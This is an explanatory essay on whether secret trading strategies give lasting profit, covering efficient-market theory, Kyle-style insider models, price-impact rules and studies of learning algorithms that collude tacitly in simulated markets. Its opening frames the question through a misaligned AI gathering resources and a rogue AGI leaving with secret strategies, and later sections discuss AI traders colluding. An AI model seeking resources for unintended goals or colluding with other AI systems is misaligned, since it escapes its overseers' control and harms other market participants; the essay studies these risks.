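# Secret and Undiscovered Strategies as a Source of Lasting Economic Advantage

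## What an economic edge is and why competition tends to remove it

An edge is a method, fact or skill that lets its holder earn more than competitors who take similar risks. Most edges fade because rivals discover what works, copy it and push the profit down. A few have lasted. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, for example, has earned very high returns for three decades with trading methods that the firm has never published. If many AI systems compete to make money, could one of them also grow rich from an opportunity that the others have not found?

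Such contests already exist on a small scale. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, had 13 AI models make 3,198 trading decisions in China's stock market under the same conditions. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arena in which several AI agents, each starting with $10,000 of simulated money, have traded American shares against one another since November 2025.

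The question matters to people who study AI risk because money helps with almost any goal. Thompson (2025), *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out the standard argument that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would probably seek resources whatever its final goal was. How much it could gather depends partly on its rivals. Thompson argues that competing superintelligent systems would restrain one another, because people could move to another system if one robbed them too heavily. Market competition limits a system's gains differently, by bidding profits away, but rivals can bid away only the profits they know how to earn.

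An AI system that starts with little money may still matter a good deal if it knows something profitable that others do not. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) illustrates this with an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's capital. Even if the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year, catching up takes about 13 years. At more ordinary rates, such as 10 percent a year against 5, it takes about two centuries. But an employee who also knows the fund's secret strategies has taken something worth perhaps a tenth of the fund. The numbers are invented, and the tenth is a guess.

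### Excess return, signal and Sharpe ratio

A trader's higher earnings mean little until we subtract what the same risk would normally earn. The remainder is the excess return, or alpha. Suppose safe government bonds pay 4 percent a year. A trader buys some shares and bets against others in equal amounts, so that movements of the whole market cancel out. Money at that sort of risk should earn roughly the bond rate, so if the trader averages 10 percent, the excess return is about 6 percentage points.

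The Sharpe ratio measures how reliable that profit is. Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, writes it as S = μ/σ, where μ is the expected excess return (the return above the risk-free rate) and σ is the standard deviation of the excess return, its typical swing from year to year. If the trader's excess return has a standard deviation of 3 points, the ratio is 6/3 = 2. A second trader, equally insulated from the market, averages 12 points above bonds with a standard deviation of 24, a ratio of 0.5. The second trader beats bonds by twice as much on average but, if returns follow a bell curve, does worse than bonds in about three years out of ten, compared with about one year in forty-four for the first trader.

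The first trader can also borrow at the bond rate to invest four times as much money. This raises the excess return to 24 points and the standard deviation to 12, which is double the second trader's profit at half the risk. So a small, steady edge can beat a large, erratic one if the steady strategy has room for more money.

A signal is a measurable pattern that helps predict a price or another outcome. It becomes an edge only if trading on it makes a profit. For example, Fama (1991) reported in *Efficient Capital Markets* that one week's return had a correlation of around 0.3 with the next week's for portfolios of smaller New York stocks, compared with 0.09 for the largest. But part of this pattern came from out-of-date prices of shares that had not traded recently, and nobody could still buy at those prices.

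### Four sources of advantage

People use "edge" for situations that differ in who knows what, and that end in different ways.

A secret is something one party knows and guards. The Medallion fund's methods are the usual example. A secret stops being profitable when it leaks or when somebody else discovers it independently.

An undiscovered opportunity is one that nobody knows about yet, so examples can be identified only in hindsight. The Massachusetts lottery ran a game called Cash WinFall in which, once the jackpot pool reached $2 million, the money "rolled down" to smaller prizes. In those draws a $2 ticket was worth more than $2. According to the state Inspector General's account in The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012), a student named James Harvey was comparing lotteries for a final-term project in January 2005 and needed only a few days to see that the game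 could make a profit. The opportunity was only partly undiscovered. The Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* acknowledges that the lottery had designed roll-down draws to pay better, and a lottery official's explanation supported Harvey's calculations. The undiscovered part was the business of buying tickets by the hundred thousand.

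Some advantages rest on a public fact that other people disbelieve or ignore. John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, recounts the finding that professional fund managers do not systematically beat a broad portfolio that simply holds the market. The studies are public, yet many savers still pay managers' fees. A saver who believes the studies pays less and, at similar risk, does better than the average customer of those managers. This kind of advantage does not have to be kept secret, and it lasts as long as the disbelief does. It is also the easiest kind to believe you have when you don't, because people who are wrong about a market also think that others are ignoring something.

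Rivals can fully understand other advantages, such as private data, speed or a licence, but cannot copy them cheaply. A consultant quoted in Whyte (2020), *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*, describes high-frequency trading as a technology business in which firms that spend more on researchers, computers and data gain a bigger lead.

Real cases move from one condition to another. Cash WinFall began as an undiscovered opportunity, became an open secret on one campus, and was always tedious to copy. Lottery rules forbade computer-generated betting slips, so Harvey's group filled them in by hand and then had to find shops willing to process thousands of tickets at a time. "It was really a grind," Harvey told the investigators. These distinctions matter for competing AI systems because some advantages are much harder than others to keep against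 an equally intelligent rival. Such a rival may well find an unguarded opportunity, but it can't get a licence through intelligence alone.

### Why known opportunities vanish

The classic case against lasting edges is the efficient-market argument. Fama's 1970 survey, *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane explains that if a signal shows a share will be worth more than its price, competing traders buy the share and raise its price until it reflects the signal's information. Suppose the share trades at $100 and the signal implies $105. The first buyer gains nearly $5, while later buyers pay $102, then $104, and gain less. Once the price reaches $105, the signal is still accurate, but traders can no longer profit from it.

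Fama put this formally. Let Φ be the information that prices reflect, and let z be the next period's return minus the return that investors normally require for the risk. Efficiency means that the expected value of z, given Φ, is zero, so no trading rule based only on Φ can have a positive expected excess return. Free information, costless trading and universal agreement would be enough to make a market efficient, but Fama did not think all three were necessary. A market may be efficient if "sufficient numbers" of investors have the information.

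The argument then depends on what Φ contains. Fama sorted the evidence by information set: past prices, other public information, and information to which some group has monopolistic access. He found the argument strong for the first two and found only limited evidence against it for the last. Cochrane says it does fail for inside information, since share prices usually jump when such information comes out, and they would not if they already reflected it. The argument fails for a well-kept secret for the same reason. A pattern that no trader has noticed cannot cause anyone to buy, so the mechanism cannot operate. The efficient-market argument therefore applies to opportunities that enough people know about, and it does not specify how quickly people learn of them.

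An excess return is a return above the normal one, so measuring it requires a theory of what is normal. Fama wrote in 1991 that when a strategy appears to beat the market, researchers cannot clearly tell whether the market is inefficient or the theory of normal returns is wrong.

### The reply from Grossman and Stiglitz

In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that the extreme version of the theory defeats itself. Their model has a safe asset and a risky one whose return is u = θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε in advance. The traders start out identical, so an "informed" trader is simply one who has paid. The rest watch the price and infer what they can from it. The argument goes step by step:

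1. Gathering information costs something.
2. Traders who pay can recover the cost only by taking better positions than traders who do not.
3. Traders who do not pay still learn, free of charge, whatever the price reveals.
4. Suppose the price reveals θ completely. Payers and non-payers then know the same things, and the payers are poorer by c. Each of them, being too small to affect the price, does better to stop paying.
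5. Suppose they all stop. The price now carries no news of θ and, unless c is very large, one trader who pays can profit at the expense of the rest. So this state cannot last either.
6. The market can settle only where the price reveals part of the information and leaves enough hidden to repay the search.

Grossman and Stiglitz called this resting point an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". It is possible because of noise, which in their model is random variation in the supply of the risky asset. An uninformed trader who sees a high price cannot tell whether good news or scarce supply caused it. As more traders pay for information, each one gains less, partly because the price reveals more of what they know and partly because there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from.

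In the version that they solve exactly, and as long as some traders pay and others do not, the balance is

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty facing someone who sees only the price with the uncertainty facing someone who has bought the information. If ac is 0.05, the price-watcher's variance is about 10.5 percent larger, and that gap is the whole reward for research. If c falls, the gap shrinks. Cheap research by AI systems should thus make prices more revealing and discovery less well paid, though while research costs anything at all the reward cannot vanish completely. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. Extra noise attracts extra informed traders until prices are exactly as revealing as before.

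Fama accepted the main argument in 1991, when he called the extreme version of market efficiency "surely false". He preferred a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on a bit more of it no longer exceeds the cost.

Because the traders in the model are identical, the informed end up no better off than the uninformed once they have paid c, so their reward is closer to a wage than to a fortune. To earn more, a trader must be able to search at a lower cost than the others or see something they cannot buy at any price. Human traders differ in these ways, but AI systems built from the same AI model may differ very little, which would make them more like the identical traders of the 1980 model. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) notes that copies may also bargain as one party, in which case they would not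 be rivals. The 1980 model covers a single period, so it cannot show how long a discoverer stays ahead. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) extends the reasoning to how quickly AI traders erode a signal, using theory and simulation rather than observed returns.

### What fixes the worth of an edge

Who earns the reward, and for how long, depends on five quantities: the profit per use, the capacity (how much money the holder can invest before their own activity uses up the profit), the rate of leaks, the rate of independent rediscovery, and the fall in profit once rivals arrive. The lottery case provides a rough figure or an anecdote for each.

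The Inspector General's office assumed a profit of at least 20 percent before tax on each dollar bet. Harvey calculated that the best purchase was generally about 300,000 tickets a draw, which cost $600,000, so a good draw made a profit of about $120,000. Over seven years the group bet $17 million to $18 million and made an estimated $3.5 million or more, which its members had to share. The edge was nearly riskless, but the game was too small to make anyone very rich.

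Word spread around the campus at once, and as many as six similar betting pools formed that term, though none of the others seems to have lasted long or grown large. Publicity eventually ended the opportunity. Lottery officials had known about the heavy betting for years (UPI, 2012), but the lottery stopped waiving its daily sales limits for the syndicates only after *The Boston Globe* wrote about the betting in 2011.

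Other people had found the same opportunity, apparently without Harvey's help. The NZ Herald mentions a syndicate led by a biomedical researcher at Boston University, and the Treasurer's office counted four syndicates. After one roll-down in May 2011, three groups held 1,105 of the 1,605 winning tickets. Harvey adjusted the size of his orders to what he expected the others to bet. The syndicates still profited despite this competition, spending a combined $40 million and winning an estimated $48 million, according to UPI. Ordinary players kept refilling the pot by buying tickets between roll-downs, much as uninformed traders' losses fund informed traders' profits in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

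Competition may reduce profits more in other markets. Xu and Shulman assumed that a second seller of the same AI model would halve the available profits. Ben Pace, commenting on their essay, objected that two sellers can undercut each other down to the cost of production, which would reduce profits by far more than half. Xu replied that theory did support this, but that a brief search had found no data on what happens in practice.

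## How profits fall when rivals learn the same strategy

Economic theory predicts that a trader in a financial market loses slightly more than half of their profit when the first rival learns their strategy, which is close to the halving that Xu and Shulman assumed. This estimate comes from a model, not from trading records. The loss is much larger if the two traders can trade repeatedly, and smaller if they know different things.

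### One trader who knows the value

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market for a single asset with an informed trader, who knows what the asset will turn out to be worth, uninformed traders, who buy and sell at random, and a market maker, who takes the other side of everybody's orders. The traders all submit their orders at the same time. The market maker sees only the sum of the orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value given that sum. Because market makers compete, they make no profit on average, so the informed trader's average gain equals the uninformed traders' average loss.

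The informed trader in this model knows a fact rather than a method. But a trading signal gives its holder a new fact of this kind each time it works, so the model describes a single use of such a signal.

Suppose everybody except one informed trader expects a share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10. The informed trader knows it is worth $110. The uninformed traders' net order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In Kyle's solution, the market maker then raises the price by half a cent for every share in the total order. If the informed trader buys x shares, the average profit in dollars is 10 − 0.005x per share, or (10 − 0.005x)x in total. This is largest at x = 1,000, where the price rises to $105 on average and the trader makes an average profit of $5,000.

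The uninformed traders' orders hide the informed trader's. If the uninformed traders didn't trade, any order would have to come from the informed trader, and the price would go straight to $110. But they may sell 1,000 shares just as the informed trader buys 1,000. The orders then net to zero and the price stays at $100.

In general, let σv be the standard deviation of the asset's value and σu the standard deviation of the uninformed order. The informed trader buys σu/σv shares for each dollar of mispricing. Each share in the total order moves the price by λ = σv/(2σu). This is the price impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price against the trader. The expected profit is s/2, where s = σvσu. In the example, s is $10,000. Twice as much uninformed trading would double the profit, because the informed trader could trade twice as many shares without moving the price any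 further.

### Why a sole holder trades slowly

If the market opens many times before the value becomes public, each purchase reveals a little of the secret and makes later purchases more expensive, so the informed trader has a reason to spread the orders out. Kyle showed that as the openings come closer together and trading becomes continuous, the secret enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reaches the true value only at the end. The informed trader's expected profit is then s, twice the profit from a single opening.

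In the example, that is $10,000 from two sources. The trader makes about $5,000 by buying in small parcels as the price rises from $100 to $110, paying $105 on average. The other $5,000 comes from the uninformed traders, whose random orders keep pushing the price away from $110. The informed trader profits each time by trading it back toward $110.

Such a trader is also hard to spot, because uninformed orders cause nearly all the short-run movement in the price. The informed trader's orders are small by comparison, but they tend to go in the same direction from one period to the next, and they eventually determine where the price settles.

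This patience depends on some favourable conditions. One is that the trader is indifferent to risk. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, found that a lone trader who dislikes risk buys much faster, because the prices of later trades are uncertain. Another is that Kyle's trader receives only one secret. In a textbook chapter, *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, Vives (2009) describes later work by Chau and Vayanos in which the trader keeps receiving new information. The more often that trader can trade, the faster the information comes out. Vives attributes this to impatience, which may come from a fear that the information will leak or go stale. So a holder who merely suspects that somebody else is close to the same discovery has a reason to hurry.

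### What each extra rival costs

Go back to a single opening, but suppose that N traders know the value. Write g for the gap between the value and the old price, and suppose each trader buys βg shares. One trader who buys x shares while the other N − 1 follow that rule earns, on average,

(g − λx − λ(N − 1)βg) · x.

The best choice of x is g(1 − λ(N − 1)β)/(2λ). Since all the traders are in the same position, x must equal βg, and solving for β gives 1/((N + 1)λ). Together the traders close N/(N + 1) of the gap, which is half for one trader and two thirds for two.

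The market maker still has to set a price that is the best estimate of the value. This requires λ = (σv/σu) · √N/(N + 1). The uninformed traders push the price against themselves whenever they trade, and lose λσu² on average. Their loss is the informed traders' gain, so

total profit = s · √N/(N + 1)

profit per trader = s/(√N(N + 1)).

Dridi and Germain (2000) give both formulas in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*. The last two columns below show the results for the share worth $110.

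| Traders who know the value | Total profit | Profit of each | Average price | Profit of each in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50s | 0.500s | $105.00 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 0.47s | 0.236s | $106.67 | $2,357 |
| 10 | 0.29s | 0.029s | $109.09 | $287 |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.001s | $109.90 | $10 |

When the first rival learns the secret, the holder's profit falls by 53 percent, but the two traders together earn only 6 percent less than the holder earned alone. Nearly everything the holder loses goes to the rival, and the uninformed traders are hardly better off. Later rivals reduce the existing holders' profits by smaller percentages; an eleventh trader, for instance, reduces the profit of each of the existing ten by about 13 percent. If secrecy is worth paying for, it is worth most while only one trader has the secret.

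A second trader in Kyle's market does not wipe out the profit, because traders there choose quantities, and each holds back a little to avoid raising the price of everything they buy. Ben Pace expected a second seller to wipe out the profit, but his sellers compete on price. Dridi and Germain quote earlier economists who compared Kyle's market to a Cournot oligopoly, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce. Profits there fall with every new firm but do not disappear when the second one enters.

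### Rivals who can trade repeatedly

The mild result for two traders does not hold when trading is repeated. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models a market that opens many times, with two or more traders who know the same secret. They compete so aggressively that their trading reveals most of the secret very quickly. As the time between openings shrinks towards zero, the secret is revealed immediately.

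A lone informed trader buys slowly to keep the price low for later purchases. If a rival has the same information, the rival's buying will soon raise the price anyway, so neither gains by waiting and both buy immediately. Once the price reflects their information, the market maker can learn nothing more from orders and stops moving the price in response to them. After that, uninformed traders no longer lose money by trading. The informed traders' total profit comes only from those who traded in the first moments, so it shrinks towards zero.

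Frequent trading therefore doubles a sole holder's profit but nearly eliminates profit when two traders share the secret. This is far harsher than the table suggests, and today's electronic markets are much closer to continuous trading than to a single auction. However, the result depends on the strong assumptions that the two traders know exactly the same thing and that each knows the other knows it. A holder who wrongly believed the secret was still safe would keep buying slowly while an alert rival took most of the profit.

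### When rivals know different things

*Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1996) drops the assumption that traders have identical knowledge. Each trader in the model has a separate, imperfect estimate of the asset's value, and these estimates may be closely or loosely correlated. The initial correlation significantly affects the traders' profits. The more alike the estimates are, the harder the traders compete and the more of their information reaches the price.

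Suppose one trader has discovered that a company's European business is worth $4 a share more than people think, and another has discovered that its American business is worth $6 a share more. Only the first trader's orders can move the price to reflect the European discovery. Nobody else is racing to use it, so the first trader can spread those orders out, much as Kyle's lone trader does. If both traders had discovered both facts, each would have to trade on them quickly, before the other did.

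Partly informed traders can even stop competing and hold back their trades. Vives explains that the market maker gradually learns the average of the traders' estimates. Once that average is nearly public, a trader whose estimate is above it can infer that a rival's is below it, so their remaining private information points in opposite directions. The rival also learns more from the total order than the market maker does. Trading aggressively would mostly reveal information to the rival, so each trader waits for the other to move first, in what Vives calls a waiting game.

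Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the problem for continuous trading and found, surprisingly, that after some date prices reveal less than they would if a single trader held all the information. They also confirmed that when traders have identical information, there is no equilibrium of the usual kind, because at any pace of trading at least one of them would want to trade faster.

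Dridi and Germain's formulas show how much different information is worth in the single-opening version. Let every trader's estimate contain an independent error, with a variance τ times that of the asset's value. Total profit becomes

s · √N · √(1 + τ)/(N + 1 + 2τ).

Some error in the traders' estimates of the value raises everyone's profit if there are at least four traders, because they gain more from weaker competition than they lose from worse trades. With three or fewer, any error lowers their profits. For N traders, profit is highest when τ is (N − 3)/2. Ten traders with that much error make 0.37s in total, compared with 0.29s if they all know the value exactly. A hundred traders make 0.36s instead of 0.10s.

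Those hundred traders are poorly informed, though, as each one's estimate has a correlation of only 0.14 with the true value. If the size of the error stays fixed while more traders arrive, total profit still eventually falls towards zero, so different information slows the loss of profit to competition but doesn't stop it.

The errors must also be independent. If ten traders share a single estimate, the formula for identical traders applies again, and they make only about 0.14s, a little over a third of what they would make with independent errors. Holden and Subrahmanyam considered identical information a fair assumption for company insiders but a poor one for security analysts, who study the same firms in different ways. AI systems built from the same model may be more like the insiders. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that such systems may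 share errors, as may systems trained on similar data.

### Might AI traders avoid competing?

So far each trader has taken any available profit, regardless of the effect on the others. Traders would earn more if they held back together. In the single-opening example, ten traders acting as one would share $5,000, or $500 each instead of $287. They would gain even more under frequent trading, because they would share all of s instead of almost nothing.

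But each of them would be tempted to cheat. If nine traders buy their agreed 100 shares, the tenth does best by buying 550, and makes about $1,500 while the others' profits drop to $275 each. The others would struggle to notice, because an extra 450 shares is small compared with uninformed orders that typically swing by 1,000.

Algorithms might still cooperate. According to the 2026 survey, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms. Without communicating, the algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level and punished any that undercut. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tried something similar in a financial market.

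The simulated market extends Kyle's. Each period has a new asset, and two or more speculators know its value exactly. Uninformed traders place random orders as before. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys when its price falls below the usual level. The market maker tries to keep prices accurate but also to avoid holding a large stock of the asset, so prices can stray from the best estimate of value, which they never do in Kyle's version.

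Each speculator is a Q-learning algorithm, a program that learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just made + ρ × best value available next period).

Here α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is the weight on future profits. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest value in the table, but it sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. All the speculators in a simulation run the same algorithm with the same settings. They remember only the previous period and cannot send messages to each other.

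*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) compares the algorithms' profits with two benchmarks, full competition and a perfect cartel. Profits were often above the competitive level. This happened when there was little uninformed trading and when there was a lot, but not in between, and the two cases had different causes.

When there was little uninformed trading and prices followed value only loosely, the algorithms learned to punish aggressive trading. They traded gently as long as the price stayed near the level that gentle trading would produce. If it moved much further, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everybody's profits. In the 1980s, economists had described cartels that work this way. Dou and colleagues also proved that this method works for perfectly rational traders only if they can detect cheating from prices and informed orders don't move prices so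 much that no profit is left to protect. These two conditions cannot both hold if uninformed trading is heavy or prices are highly efficient. Kyle's original market has fully efficient prices, so punishment could not sustain collusion there.

When uninformed trading was heavy, the algorithms learned no such threats. Instead, a flaw in how they learn kept them from trading aggressively. If an algorithm tries a large order and loses money because the uninformed orders happened to go the wrong way, it lowers its estimate of that order and stops using it, so later results never correct the estimate. A lucky result does get corrected, because the algorithm keeps using that order until the average comes down. Large orders have the most variable results, so they are the most likely to be dropped after an unlucky loss. The algorithms therefore all end up under-reacting to their information, and they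 make more money as a result. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity" and the learned punishments "artificial intelligence".

The timid kind of collusion looks fragile if the rivals are highly capable. A system that understood statistics could distinguish a bad strategy from bad luck, and would then trade more aggressively than the rest. Dou and colleagues accept that better algorithms might break the pattern. In an extension where the algorithms chose how sophisticated their own learning would be, the group tended to settle on less advanced versions, even though any one member could have made more by upgrading alone. But the algorithms making this choice were simple learners in a closed group. A trading firm outside the group could notice the same unclaimed profit and build a better algorithm to capture it.

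Collusion would not restore what the holder of a secret loses to the first rival. In a single auction, a sole holder earns $5,000, while two competing traders earn $2,357 each. Two traders who cooperate perfectly keep the total at $5,000 but have to split it, so each earns $2,500.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative proof of concept and note that current trading systems may not use Q-learning. Identical algorithms helped produce both kinds of collusion, although they were not strictly necessary. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a mix of trading programs and large language models would behave.

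High profits may also have an innocent explanation. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev, 2025) models two informed traders who do not know whether uninformed trading is heavy or light. This uncertainty makes them trade more cautiously, and it makes a cartel even more cautious. When the uncertainty is large enough, each competing trader expects to make more than the whole cartel would. The paper suggests that learning algorithms face this kind of uncertainty, so their high profits need not be evidence of collusion. This objection seems stronger where caution is the only sign of collusion than where algorithms learned to punish, since Dou and colleagues observed the aggressive trading that followed a large price move.

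In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the journalist Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when the Wharton authors deny any agreement, communication or intent. The word matters a good deal to a regulator, who has to decide whether anybody broke a rule, but much less to how long an edge lasts, since restrained trading preserves profits whatever it is called.

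Goldstein is more confident about real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but Goldstein argues that this problem hardly arises with AI agents, which do not distinguish between the two. However, conditions in the simulated market never change, and the same speculators meet in every period. Newcomers can enter a real market, and one who knows the same value has a strong incentive to trade aggressively against a group that is holding back. Evidence from actual trading would help settle the matter, but Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms.

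As of 2026 the research is still in progress. In a follow-up, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the algorithms some ability to plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, these algorithms together pushed its price above the new value and then sold, at the expense of traders who follow price trends. Another project mixes AI traders with human ones. It assumes that the AI is better at learning from prices, while people have sources of information that the algorithms lack. Goldstein expects people with such information to stay in the market because of it.

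## How much money a secret strategy can absorb

A trader who alone knows a signal still cannot make unlimited money from it, because beyond a certain size, a larger order loses more to price impact than it gains. In Kyle's single-auction model, the one informed trader buys or sells only enough to move the price, on average, halfway to the asset's true value.

In Kyle's model, every share moves the price by the same amount. In real markets, the early part of a large order seems to move the price more than the later part, so doubling the order moves the price only about 40 percent further.

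### The square-root rule

Traders usually split a large order into many small trades spread over minutes or hours. Let Q be the value of the whole order, V the value of all trading in that asset in a day, and σ its daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. The square-root rule puts the cost per dollar traded at about

Y · σ · √(Q/V),

where Y is a constant near one. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) gives an example. If an asset has a daily volatility of 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume costs about 2% × √0.01, or 20 basis points (0.2 percent). An order four times as large costs 40 basis points per dollar.

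One explanation is that few shares are for sale at today's price, and the number for sale at each higher price grows in proportion to its distance from today's. A buyer who raises the price by two cents then reaches four times as many shares as one who raises it by one cent, so the price rise grows with the square root of the order's size.

Researchers do not agree that this is the reason. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) found no consensus among the many theories. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) related the rule to the way prices wander almost randomly. A reply, *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026), constructed a market that satisfies Bonart's premises but in which the impact of a lone order grows faster than the square root of its size. The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on measurement.

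### How well the rule fits

The best evidence for the square-root rule comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Most earlier researchers had only the orders of a single bank or fund, but Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every account on the exchange from 2012 to 2019. For each of 2,299 stock samples, they estimated the power of Q that best described price impact. The estimates averaged 0.489, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data that obeyed the rule exactly produced the same average and nearly the same spread, so most of the variation between stocks was probably sampling noise. In the real data, Y averaged 0.84.

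American data support the rule over a narrower range. *Beyond the square root* (Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues, 2014) studied almost seven million orders and found that a square root fitted well only for orders between about 0.1 and 10 percent of a day's volume. A logarithmic curve, which flattens faster, fitted a much wider range. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) found similar limits. Below 0.1 percent, impact was closer to proportional to order size. Above 10 percent, it levelled off or fell, but the paper tentatively attributes this to traders who buy more when the price drops, so it is not good evidence that very large orders are cheap to trade.

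*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated a power of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a range of 0.32 to 0.66. This evidence is weaker because it covers one stock and Vasaikar had to infer from anonymous records which trades belonged to the same order.

The rule may be least reliable for traders with secret strategies. According to Bonart, impact is closer to linear for strategies with a relatively strong short-term signal, and a valuable secret strategy could easily have one.

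### The best order size

Suppose a signal predicts that an asset will rise by a fraction α. An order of Q dollars then earns αQ before costs, and the trader's profit is

αQ − Yσ√(Q/V) · Q.

The first term grows in proportion to Q and the second in proportion to Q^(3/2), so costs eventually win. Profit is largest where one more dollar adds as much cost as gain:

α = (3/2) · Yσ√(Q/V), which gives √(Q/V) = 2α/(3Yσ).

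At that size the cost per dollar is 2α/3. Price impact takes two thirds of the edge, and the trader keeps αQ/3.

If a signal is worth 10 basis points in a market with daily volume of $1 billion and daily volatility of 2 percent, and Y is 1, profit is highest when √(Q/V) is 0.002/0.06, or 1/30. The best order is then 1/900 of the day's volume, about $1.1 million, and it earns about $370.

| Order | Cost per dollar (basis points) | Left after cost (basis points) | Profit |
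|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 3.2 | 6.8 | $171 |
| $500,000 | 4.5 | 5.5 | $276 |
| $1.1 million | 6.6 | 3.4 | $370 |
| $2 million | 8.9 | 1.1 | $211 |
| $2.5 million | 10.0 | 0.0 | $0 |
| $4 million | 12.6 | −2.6 | −$1,060 |

Trading too little costs much less than trading too much. An order of less than half the best size can still earn three quarters of the maximum profit, while an order of $4 million loses money even though the signal is correct. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) found the same asymmetry. A trader who overestimates how quickly the impact curve flattens can lose money on a good signal.

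Their model also supports the two-thirds result, at least for a signal that does not fade while the trader is buying. If impact is linear, as in Kyle's market, the best trader gives up only half of the edge. The model also allows for impact to die away after each trade. In futures orders from the investment firm Capital Fund Management, impact died away over roughly a fifth of a day. At that speed, a trader in the model who spreads an order over a full day can buy about three times as much as one who buys everything at once.

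The $370 is therefore only a rough figure. The maximum profit is proportional to 1/Y², so it would be about $1,480 if Y were 0.5. The calculation also leaves out the cost of selling the asset afterwards. If the sale moves the price as much as the purchase did, the effect is the same as doubling Y, and the maximum profit falls to about $93.

### Why a stronger signal matters so much

Substituting the best order size into αQ/3 gives the largest possible profit:

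4Vα³/(27Y²σ²).

Doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight, because the trader can place an order four times as large and earn twice as much on each dollar. A signal worth 20 basis points makes about $2,960 in the same market, and one worth 100 basis points makes about $370,000. The rule may be less reliable for the last figure, which requires an order for 11 percent of the day's volume. If a strong signal makes price impact grow in proportion to order size, doubling the edge only multiplies the profit by four.

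A trader with a weak signal has to use it many times. Trading a hundred markets like the one in the example once a day, 250 days a year, would yield about $9.3 million annually. A signal just over twice as strong would yield as much from ten markets.

Using the signal often also makes the profit more reliable. A $1.1 million position held for a day typically gains or loses about $22,000 by chance, sixty times the expected profit, so nobody could tell from one trade whether the signal worked. Over 25,000 trades with independent outcomes, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 2.6. Outcomes are rarely independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together, so the trader would have to offset those common movements with other positions.

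Rivals who trade on the same signal share its limited capacity. Bucci and colleagues found that the market reacts to the sum of everyone's orders, regardless of who placed them. Suppose a second trader acts on the 10-basis-point signal on the same day, and each trader chooses the most profitable order size given the other's. Together they buy $1.6 million, their price impact uses up four fifths of the edge, and each earns $160. The original holder's profit falls by 57 percent, close to the 53 percent fall in Kyle's single auction.

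### Rate of return and total profit

In the table, the smallest order earns the highest return per dollar, but the $1.1 million order makes the most money. We therefore can't tell much about how much an edge is worth from its percentage return unless we also know how much money earns that return.

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) used this distinction to explain a puzzle about mutual funds, which pool many investors' savings. Professional managers do not systematically beat the market, as the first section noted, yet investors pay them well and send more money to those who have recently done well. Berk and Green showed that this could happen even if many managers were skilled and every investor was rational.

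In their model, managers differ in ability, and costs per dollar rise as a fund grows. Nobody knows a manager's ability at first, so investors learn about it from past returns. They put money into funds they expect to beat an ordinary investment of similar risk and withdraw it from funds they expect to do worse. After a good year, money flows in and raises costs per dollar until investors expect no excess return after costs and fees.

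Suppose a manager can beat the market by 6 percent a year on the first dollar, and that costs reduce this margin by one percentage point for every $100 million actively invested. Profit is greatest at $300 million, where the manager beats the market by 3 percent after costs and earns an extra $9 million. If the fee is 1.5 percent, investors will keep adding money until the fund reaches $600 million. The manager puts the other $300 million into the general market, where it earns an ordinary return. Fees then take the whole $9 million, so investors earn no excess return. A manager with half the ability would make $2.25 million from a fund of $150 million. Investors in both funds earn the same ordinary return, and the difference in skill shows only in the managers' total profits.

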